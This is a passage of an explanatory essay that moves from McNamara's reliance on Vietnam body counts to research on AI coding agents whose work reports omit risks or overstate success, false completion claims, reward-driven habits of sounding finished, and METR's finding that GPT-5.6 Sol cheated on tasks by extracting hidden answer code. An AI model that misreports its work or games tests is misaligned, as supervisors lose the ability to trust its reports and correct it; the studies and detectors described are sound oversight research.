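That same day McNamara met the "Wise Men", a group of senior statesmen who advised Johnson. He read them a CIA estimate that the bombing did not reduce the enemy's supplies enough to hamper its operations, but he did not mention that he had just proposed ending the bombing. The next day they unanimously advised Johnson to moderate the bombing but continue it, and McNamara again kept silent. Four weeks later Johnson announced that McNamara would become president of the World Bank. McNamara wrote that he never knew whether he had resigned or been fired.

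### The Systems Analysis office

Enthoven's analysts argued that the enemy started most firefights and so could limit its own losses. This was one of the strongest arguments against the body count, and Enthoven put it to McNamara in May 1967. Johnson saw the draft of 19 May, which includes the same point, so the analysts' work may well have reached him within weeks.

The office had far less effect on how the troops fought. Officials in Washington decided how many soldiers and aircraft to send, and analysts could help McNamara argue for a limit, but Westmoreland decided what the soldiers did once there. An analyst who showed that large sweeps seldom caught an enemy who avoided battle could not order a battalion to guard villages instead, and the Joint Chiefs had little interest in his advice.

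The analysts still kept studying the war, and from January 1967 they circulated their findings in a regular *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. According to the contents list of *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, part of the secret history of the war that McNamara commissioned in 1967, they also studied the economic effects of the bombing. The list includes this study among several new ones from late in the year, and the next heading is "The Year Closes on a Note of Optimism".

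### How historians explain the failure

Daddis puts much of the blame on the Army's headquarters in Saigon. He says officers measured what was easy to measure, such as operations conducted, shells fired and ambushes set. HistoryNet's review of his book says collecting statistics became a substitute for understanding the war's political and military problems. Yankelovich described a similar mistake, but Daddis attributes it to officers in Saigon who had plenty of data and no clear idea which figures mattered.

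Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, draws on Daddis to dispute both of the usual complaints about the body count. He writes that MACV collected more than 180 metrics and did not depend heavily on this one. He also thinks its total was within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth, because artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the counted deaths, and officers assessed those deaths more cautiously than patrols assessed their own kills. In his view, the Americans erred much more by underestimating how many losses the enemy would accept and how well it could control them.

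Askonas is probably right about the larger error, since McNamara reached a similar conclusion at the time. Askonas is less convincing about accuracy. An error of 15 or 20 per cent is enough to create or hide a crossover point. It is also not obvious why officers would have counted better where shells and bombs had fallen, since troops often could not search the ground afterwards.

Other writers think measurement was a secondary problem. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a chapter in a study of McNamara's Vietnam policy, describes how he supported more troops and bombing with little faith that they would succeed militarily, because he expected negotiations and therefore a short war. Better figures would not have corrected that mistake, because it was a forecast of what Hanoi would do. According to *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, another chapter of the same book, his influence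 declined after a bombing pause failed to produce talks, and Johnson began to overrule him. McNamara was therefore less able to act on his doubts as they grew.

McNamara's later reflections also concern politics more than measurement. In an extract from his memoir, reproduced on the website Alpha History, he writes that the United States could and should have withdrawn in late 1963, or in late 1964 or early 1965. He had thought the South Vietnamese were determined to fight for freedom and democracy, but he came to think that he and his colleagues had "totally misjudged the political forces within the country".

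In another extract, reproduced in *We Were Wrong, Terribly Wrong*, McNamara looks back to November 1961 and says that he and Rusk had failed to ask whether the loss of South Vietnam would bring down the rest of Southeast Asia, whether that would gravely threaten the West, and what kind of war might develop. Reports from battalions and hamlets could not have answered the first two questions.

McNamara's memoir stresses misjudgements shared by the whole administration, which is convenient for a man whom critics accuse of a personal obsession with numbers. But the memoranda he wrote at the time support his claim that he had seen the limits of the figures. They also make it harder to excuse him for staying in office and defending the war in public. *McNamara at War* (2025), a biography by Philip and William Taubman, examines why he went on running a war that he privately doubted the United States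 could win.

### Whether visiting Vietnam helped

McNamara went to Vietnam often, but on some of these trips he learned little that he could not have read at his desk. Both facts count against a common explanation of the fallacy, which is that he sat in the Pentagon with his tables and would have understood the war if he had seen it for himself.

Before flying to Saigon in July 1965, McNamara sent Westmoreland a list of questions, including how many more troops Westmoreland would probably need in 1966. According to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, McNamara received Westmoreland's requirements in Saigon between 16 and 20 July. The trip produced a figure of 61 battalions. A memorandum of 12 July had already proposed strengthening American forces by 63 battalions, and Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* suggests that the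 size of the build-up may have been settled before McNamara left. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the 63 battalions were an addition to the armed forces as a whole. Still, because McNamara sent his questions ahead, he was likely to hear mainly about the things he already had in mind.

Danang is a clearer case, if Halberstam's story is true. An officer who knew the area stopped describing it to McNamara in his own terms because he could see what McNamara preferred. Phillips says that at a conference in Honolulu in July 1962, McNamara interrupted to point out, correctly, that slide 319 was inconsistent with slide 5. He was very good at catching contradictions in a report. But to catch an error that two slides shared, he would have needed someone in the room who knew better and was willing to speak up.

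Some visits to Vietnam left McNamara more pessimistic. After a trip in November 1965, he told Johnson that the Saigon government was surviving but not winning wide support, as *This Day In History* reports. He also forecast that the enemy would grow from the equivalent of 110 battalions to more than 150 by the end of 1966. His bleakest memorandum of 1966 followed his October trip. It is hard to tell how much he learned from the trip itself, because he attached intelligence reports on the bombing that were also pessimistic.

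Officers close to the war also fell into the fallacy. Ewell pressed his division for a high body count while commanding it in the Mekong Delta, and Askonas thinks the body count did more harm in the field than at headquarters. Short commands left officers little time to build up a local government, so those nearest to the fighting often had the strongest reasons to care about the body count.

Distance mattered, but visiting was not enough to overcome it. A visitor could gain situated judgement only if he let people talk about what they thought was important and they could tell him bad news without harming their careers. Everyone in the tent at Danang could see which kind of briefing had pleased McNamara.

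### Which decisions the numbers shaped

The fallacy describes McNamara better in 1965 than in late 1966. In a 1965 memorandum to Johnson, reproduced in Sage American History's *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he wrote that the Viet Cong were winning largely because the ratio of guerrilla to anti-guerrilla forces was unfavourable to the government, and he recommended a large expansion of American forces. The ratio made the problem look like a shortage of soldiers, which the United States could fix. It didn't measure how willing South Vietnam's soldiers were to fight, whom the villagers supported, or Hanoi's ability to send more men in reply. This is probably the most important decision in which a number misled him, though his fear of losing South Vietnam to communism would have pushed him towards escalation anyway.

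By October 1966 McNamara was using numbers to argue for restraint, with some success. He recommended a limit of 470,000 troops, which was approved. In the summer of 1967 Johnson set a new ceiling of 525,000, well below the 670,000 that Westmoreland wanted. McNamara's figures were only part of the reason, since the full request would have required Johnson to call up the reserves and face a bitter debate in Congress.

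The figures had much less effect on the bombing. In January 1966 McNamara recommended expanding it, although he expected the enemy's supplies to keep flowing. In October he advised Johnson to hold it at its current level, but the administration approved an expansion in April 1967. The bombing also continued after his memorandum of November 1967. On 31 March 1968, a month after McNamara left the Pentagon, Johnson announced that he was stopping the bombing of most of North Vietnam. He set the limit at the 20th parallel, as McNamara had proposed the previous May, but by the time he did so the Tet Offensive had turned much of the American public against the war.

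## What AI agents' work reports leave out or get wrong

A developer who gives a long programming task to an AI agent usually learns how it went from the agent itself. Suppose her online shop sometimes charges customers twice. She asks a coding agent to fix the fault, then goes to a meeting. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and tries again when something fails. When she comes back, she finds its work report, a short message saying that it found the cause, fixed it and ran the tests.

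A developer could read the execution record instead of the agent's report. The record logs every action the agent took and every result it got, but reading it takes much longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took a median of 59 actions per session, and their final reports contained a median of four claims. A developer with several agents at work can't follow every action, so she uses the reports to decide what to accept and what to look into.

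A report can mislead her by leaving something out. Suppose the agent stops the double charges but notices that its change breaks refunds on old orders. If it reports only that it fixed the double charges, the report is true but omits the broken refunds, which she most needs to know about.

A report can also make a claim that the agent's work doesn't support. For example, the claim that refunds still work is false if the agent saw one fail. If the agent never tried a refund, the claim is unsupported, though it may happen to be true. The developer can check such a claim against the execution record, but she doesn't know to look for something the report omits.

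### How much reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A language model given only the report identified about a fifth of the kinds of action the agent had taken. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the code will need fixing.

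Many of these omissions are harmless. A report that listed all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and the developer doesn't need to know that the agent opened the same file twice. Researchers have to check for particular facts to find out whether reports also leave out things that matter.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe CTXGAP, a study in which they gave coding agents 37 tasks from a public collection of real faults in open-source software. In each task, the user told the agent, in four stages, to investigate the fault, fix it, run tests and assess any remaining risk. The agent reported back after each stage.

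At the end of each stage, a language model extracted facts such as failed attempts, decisions and risks from the execution record and wrote questions about a sample of them. A model then tried to answer the same questions from different material, and a separate judging step gave each answer full, partial or no credit. The table shows the average scores on 4,799 questions.

| Source of the answers | Score |
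|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| The terminal history, meaning the text the agent's program displayed as it worked | 73.6% |
| The full execution record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

The agents could answer nearly all the questions, but their reports contained only about half the answers. A developer could have learned most of the rest by asking the agents, if she had known what to ask. Reading the terminal history would have closed about half the gap between the reports and the full record, but it was nearly four times as long as the reports.

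The gap remained when the agent succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the fault in 30 of the 37 tasks. At the end of those 30 tasks, the reports still scored 34.8 percentage points lower than the full record, even though the user had by then explicitly asked about remaining risks.

### A password change in Django

One of the tasks involved Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent found a risk for sites that had built custom user accounts in a certain way. If someone on such a site changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the server could return an error (HTTP 500) instead of logging that device out.

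The agent's analysis of this risk was in the execution record, but its reports did not explain when the error would occur. A model that read the full record answered a question about the risk correctly in all three attempts, and a model that read only the reports failed all three times. A developer who relied on the reports would have had no particular reason to test a password change on two devices before releasing the new code. Xu and colleagues do not claim that any real supervisor made this mistake.

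Other unanswered questions were less important. In a task on the testing tool pytest, the agent temporarily removed its changes to see how the old code behaved. The command crashed before any tests ran, so the agent restored its changes and repeated the comparison successfully. The agent reported only the final results, which is probably all most developers would want.

The gap would matter little if it came mostly from such details, so Xu and colleagues had two language models judge which questions in a sample were relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions that both models judged relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points.

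Reports often mentioned a subject but said too little about it. Two people examined 195 of the facts behind the gap, and each attributed more than half of the gap to subjects the reports had mentioned in too little detail. Adding another mention without detail did not help readers answer the questions. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points, so reports could give a supervisor somewhat more information without taking longer to read.

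Language models did all the reading in this study, and human supervisors might do better or worse. A person who knows the project might guess a risk the report does not mention, but might also skim the full record and miss things a model would find. The questions also came from the execution record, which gave readers of that record an advantage.

One model did most of the work of choosing facts, writing questions and answering them. When the researchers repeated these steps with a different model, they got a similar gap of 39.8 points. They did not choose the 37 tasks at random, and included relatively few of the hardest ones. The gap was slightly larger in the full set of 76 tasks, at 43.8 points, so there is no sign that the selection exaggerated it.

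### False and unsupported claims

In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass." The log showed that it had searched the text of the test files but never run a test. The researchers also tried to measure how often such claims occurred by using a language model as the judge, but its judgments matched theirs so poorly that they drew no conclusion from the result.

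For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared each of 435 reports with the record of the work before it, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and more than one in 100 of those.

The researchers called a claim "unfaithful" if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. An unfaithful claim was not necessarily a lie, or even false. An agent that tested one part of a program and reported that the whole program worked would have made an unfaithful claim even if the program did work.

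Yang and colleagues classified 339 such claims from a separate collection of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and it had then admitted or corrected the error. Some claims belonged to more than one group.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent the change to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
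| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One component blamed for a silent audio player, although no test had singled it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", although the health check applied to the old one |

The 69.3 per cent figure may be too high for reports in general. This collection contains only errors that somebody noticed, and users are more likely to notice that a program still doesn't work than that a count is slightly wrong.

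Many of the overstated claims had real work behind them. The agent that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong branch, or working copy of the code. Officers who padded a body count reported deaths that had not happened, whereas this agent overstated what its work had achieved. The passing tests were good evidence about the code, but they did not show whether it had reached the branch the user needed.

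### Twenty reports a day

Suppose a supervisor receives 20 reports a day and 37.24 per cent of them contain an unfaithful claim. That is about seven unfaithful reports a day, or 37 in a five-day week. If she checked five of each day's reports at random and caught every unfaithful claim in them, she would find about two of the unfaithful reports and accept the other five or six.

This rate may not apply to her own agents. The 435 reports came from developers who worked on public projects and had agreed to share their sessions, and Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all such reports. Her agents might be newer, or her tasks harder. The true rate in the sample could also be higher, because the researchers could not settle some claims from the record and left them unresolved. A report counts as unfaithful whether it gets a minor number wrong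 or says that a security fix is in use when it isn't.

### What developers complained about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which developers objected to what an agent had done, and found 16,118. Agents had reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. Breaking the developer's explicit rules and misunderstanding what the developer wanted were more common. For example, an agent would say that an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't.

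This percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. The study also could not detect false claims that developers believed, or ones they noticed and fixed without telling the agent.

From February 2025 to April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more common. If, hypothetically, episodes fell from 100 to 70 while the share involving false reports rose from 20 to 25 per cent, the number of false reports would fall from 20 to about 18. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing their work.

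The three studies of real sessions share some of their data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. So did Yang and colleagues, and more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from it. If developers who share their sessions use agents in unusual ways, that would affect all three studies.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36 per cent) they told the customer that they had done the job. For example, an agent might say that it had paid a refund when the database contained no such payment. These false reports occurred in about 6 per cent of all the conversations.

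The rate depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failures on airline tasks and 47 per cent on retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent on telephone and internet tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that independent checking discourages false claims or corrects them before the conversation ends. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani calls for tests in more settings.

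### Reports of progress

A supervisor may also want to track an agent's progress before it finishes. Many of the programs that run AI agents need to track it too, because they use the agent's own signals to decide whether it should continue or stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to raise a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the task done at 27.5, and the program stopped.

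The researchers asked models to label their progress throughout simulated customer-service tasks and compared the labels with the true state of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90 per cent of the time before they had changed anything and at least 87 per cent after they had finished, but only 6 to 12 per cent in between.

Most of the errors in the middle of a task understated progress, because the model reported a stage it had already passed. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, made no errors there once the researchers ignored a formatting problem, but it recognised only 48 per cent of finished tasks as finished. Because agents sometimes understate their progress, a supervisor who discounted every progress report would correct some errors and make others worse.

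In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. An agent might, for example, have to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The researchers stopped the script after the first step, and nine models falsely reported completion in 6.2 per cent of their responses.

The researchers then took away the tool the model needed for the next step and added a note that another system would handle that step. The task was no nearer to completion, but the models now falsely reported completion in 64.4 per cent of their responses. Part of the rise came from models giving progress reports more often. Among responses that included a progress report, the share that falsely reported completion also rose, from about 20 to 85 per cent.

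The experiment changed two things at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of losing the tool. The models may also have used "completed" to mean they had nothing left to do, which would have been a reasonable way to describe their own part. But a supervisor who reads "completed" is likely to think the participants know about the new time. If the other system fails to notify them, her display will still show a finished task. She could reduce this risk by having agents report separately on their own part and on the task as a whole.

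### Why agents make these errors

None of these studies shows that an agent intended to deceive anyone, and inaccurate reports have several possible causes that do not require intent. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48 per cent of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, because the conversation showed the error but not what led to it.

Training is one cause of inaccurate reports. Companies often train coding agents by having them attempt a task, running automatic tests on the result and reinforcing behaviour that passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that if a wrong solution passes the tests, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. An agent that stopped early, announced success and passed the tests would become more likely to do the same again.

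Using another AI model as the judge may not solve this. Advani found that AI judges gave conversations higher scores for completion when the agent used confident closing language, whether or not it had done the job. Agents trained on such scores could learn to sound finished, as Goodhart's law would predict. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may favour working code and reports of completion over honest reporting, which is harder to measure, but they did not test this explanation.

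Summarising is another possible cause. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the program often replaces the agent's history with a shorter summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as routine in long tasks. A summary can leave out a failed test. It can also distort the state of the task, as *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found when it tested twelve models.

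*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes one way this can happen. The summary often contains plans as well as results, and the agent cannot later tell a plan that a model wrote from a fact that the work established. If the summary of the online shop's repair said that refunds would work after the change, the agent might later report this as a finding.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's findings fit this explanation. Agents' reports matched what they had done when they followed their plans, but the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. The researchers could not say whether summarising, training or something else was responsible.

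An agent can also misread a result. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean." But from that line, it could tell only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

### Checking reports against the record

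Researchers could find all these errors because they could compare the reports with logs of what the coding agents did. The program that runs the agent, not the agent itself, records these logs automatically. A supervisor who doubts that an agent ran the tests can check in a few minutes. Officials in Washington had no similar way to check the body count, because they could not go back to a battlefield and count again.

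She can also ask the agent directly, though this works better for omissions than for false claims. Agents in the CTXGAP study answered 93.6 per cent of direct questions correctly. But when Wang and colleagues asked six models about the state of an unfinished task they had wrongly reported as completed, all 820 answers repeated the false claim.

A supervisor can't check every claim in an agent's reports, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an AI system that checks them for her. It picks out the claims in a report, compares each with the record of the preceding work, and gives its verdict with the evidence. For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items would appear as the user scrolled down. FaithDetector found that the user had to press a button to load them.

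The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and it achieved a macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 93.06 per cent. Its precision was 90.93 per cent, so about one in eleven of the claims it flagged as unfaithful was a false alarm. Its recall was 86.98 per cent, so it missed about one in eight unfaithful claims.

The F1 score is an average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low:

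F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score is 88.91 per cent for unfaithful claims and 97.21 per cent for faithful ones. The headline figure, macro-F1, is the simple average of the two, so it is higher than the score for the claims that worry a supervisor most. The detector still did much better than the same AI model when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, which found only 60 per cent of them.

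The test left out claims the researchers could not settle from the record. If an agent says a website now looks right on a customer's phone, and the log contains nothing from the phone, FaithDetector has no evidence to check the claim against. The researchers also developed and tested FaithDetector on sessions from the same public collection, so it may do worse in a company with different tools and projects.

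FaithDetector also checks only the claims a report makes. If every sentence in the Django reports was accurate, FaithDetector would have flagged nothing, and the developer would still not have known about the password problem.

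## Scores and activity counts that companies use to track AI work

A company with hundreds of developers, each running several agents, generates far more work reports than its managers could check. Many managers instead follow the work on a dashboard, a display of indicators that lets one person track many workers or agents. The indicators may measure how much people use AI, how much work they produce with it, or whether that work benefits anyone.

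Suppose a manager wants to know how well AI is serving the online shop that charged customers twice. She can count tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes, and which AI companies commonly use to calculate bills. She can count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a developer or an agent submits for others to review and merge into the program's main version. Or she can count the customers who are still charged twice.

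| What the indicator counts | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Tokens, staff who use AI, agents running | Whether the work was needed |
| Output | Pull requests, share of code written by AI | Whether the code helped anyone |
| Results | Releases, customers, reliability | How much of the change was due to AI |

The manager cares about the number of double charges, but she may have to wait weeks for that count, and it can change for several reasons. If complaints fall after the repair, the repair may have worked, or sales may have been slow. She can see the token count at once, so she will naturally choose it if she measures whatever is easy.

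### Leaderboards for token use

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of token use called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) wrote in Fortune that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

Gizmodo reported that Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages roughly 700 million per person. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average and enough text to fill Wikipedia 44 times, based on a New York Times comparison that Gizmodo cites.

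Some employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers, according to The Decoder. Readers of the leaderboard would have had trouble telling them from colleagues who had used as many tokens on a hard problem. Within days of the first report, a notice replaced the rankings. The notice, which did not mention waste, described the rankings as a bit of fun and said they had closed because their data had been shared outside the company.

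Amazon also tracked token use. It told employees that the figures would not count in their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that several had told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. People's beliefs about how a number is used can evidently create the pressure that Goodhart's law describes, whatever the official policy.

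By the summer some companies were trying to limit AI use. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Uber had spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months, and in June it capped employees' spending on tokens. A cap controls the bill but applies whatever the work is worth, so a developer who reaches it halfway through a useful repair has to stop, even if others below the cap are wasting tokens.

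IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* explains that companies using the leaderboards assumed people who experimented more would become skilled sooner and find valuable new uses for the tools. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" by an engineer paid $500,000 who used too few tokens. IBM sells AI services and Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so both gain when use goes up. Still, when nobody has tried the tools, counting who has is a sensible first step for a manager. The count becomes less useful once everyone has tried them, because it doesn't distinguish skilled users from wasteful ones.

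### A company that set out to double its pull requests

AI use and output can rise at very different rates. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

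Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly token spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their July level. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on Claude Code for each pull request.

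To find out how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using the tools. They then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. If her pull requests rose by 50 per cent and theirs by 10 per cent, the researchers would attribute an increase of about 36 per cent to AI, since 1.5 ÷ 1.1 is roughly 1.36.

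The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects company-wide changes. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. These gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

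There is little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The share that reviewers accepted fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers regard as essentially flat.

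This is partial evidence that a measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. At this company, pull requests seem to have remained a fair guide to how much code people were producing, though they were a weaker guide to its value. AI tools may write 60 lines where 30 would do, so larger pull requests don't rule out padding. Reverts are also an imperfect check, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change.

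The target also did not measure who was checking the code, so the company would have reported the same success whether or not people read every change closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

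The company also put no limit on what developers spent on AI tools and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From code to finished software

He and colleagues had no data on whether customers got better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, combining records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers and compared the two groups afterwards.

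In one study, commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But projects increased by only 50 per cent, and releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, by 30 per cent. At those rates, a developer who used to make 100 commits and ten releases would now make 280 commits and 13 releases.

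Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human parts of the process, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on each kind of effort for the sake of illustration:

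output = ((AI effort⁻³ + human effort⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and only AI effort rises, to 2.8, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. A manager who watched only commits could keep buying more AI long after human work had begun to limit output.

Across four large app marketplaces, the economists found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Flat usage doesn't rule out better software, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps, and better ones could replace worse ones without raising the total. Releases may also contain more than they used to, and some benefits may take longer to appear. Matching can account only for differences between developers that the economists could observe, and people who take up new tools may differ in other ways.

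The two studies are compatible. One company merged about twice as many pull requests, and among developers elsewhere, large increases in coding led to much smaller increases in releases. Neither finding shows whether the company's customers noticed a difference.

### How a scoring rule changed a model's result

Companies also judge models by their test scores, which can depend on a decision by the testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon. A 50 per cent time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours without stopping. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

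METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

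| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In an invented example, a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the four tasks where it cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so how the testers score the four cheating attempts can change it a lot.

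METR's usual rule suits someone who wants to know how much legitimate work the model can do. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success is worse, because finding the answer key is no evidence that the model could do the work. A supervisor deciding whether to let the model work on her company's systems would also want to know how often it cheats, which none of the three figures measures.

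METR considered none of them robust. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reported that it had changed no conclusions as a result. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

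### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, meant to measure how far AI is taking over the job of building AI. It uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where no AI is involved in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

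According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area measured had reached AL5.

The index measures use more than results. It records who did most of a task, but not whether the task mattered or how much sooner it was finished. It also depends on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is drawn. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of them across it, just as a small difference in a hamlet's score could change its letter grade.

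Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models could overrate Claude's part in a task, and if the records included agents' reports on their own work, any exaggeration in those reports could carry over into the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders could test the ratings simply by checking a random sample.

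Anthropic defended publishing the index by arguing that "the public needs more information", according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That defence is fair, because even an imprecise index can show that people are handing more of the work to AI, which matters to anyone concerned about human control. But the index is a poor guide to how fast the company is moving.

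### Why the index can soar while progress does not double

In August, when Claude led 26 per cent of the work, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of the work.

Both statements can be true because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process:

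overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and is now ten times faster, the whole process is only 1.31 times faster. Even if that work took no time, the process would be only 1.35 times faster, because people would still do the other 74 per cent at the old speed.

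The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller because its work needs checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic, which called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

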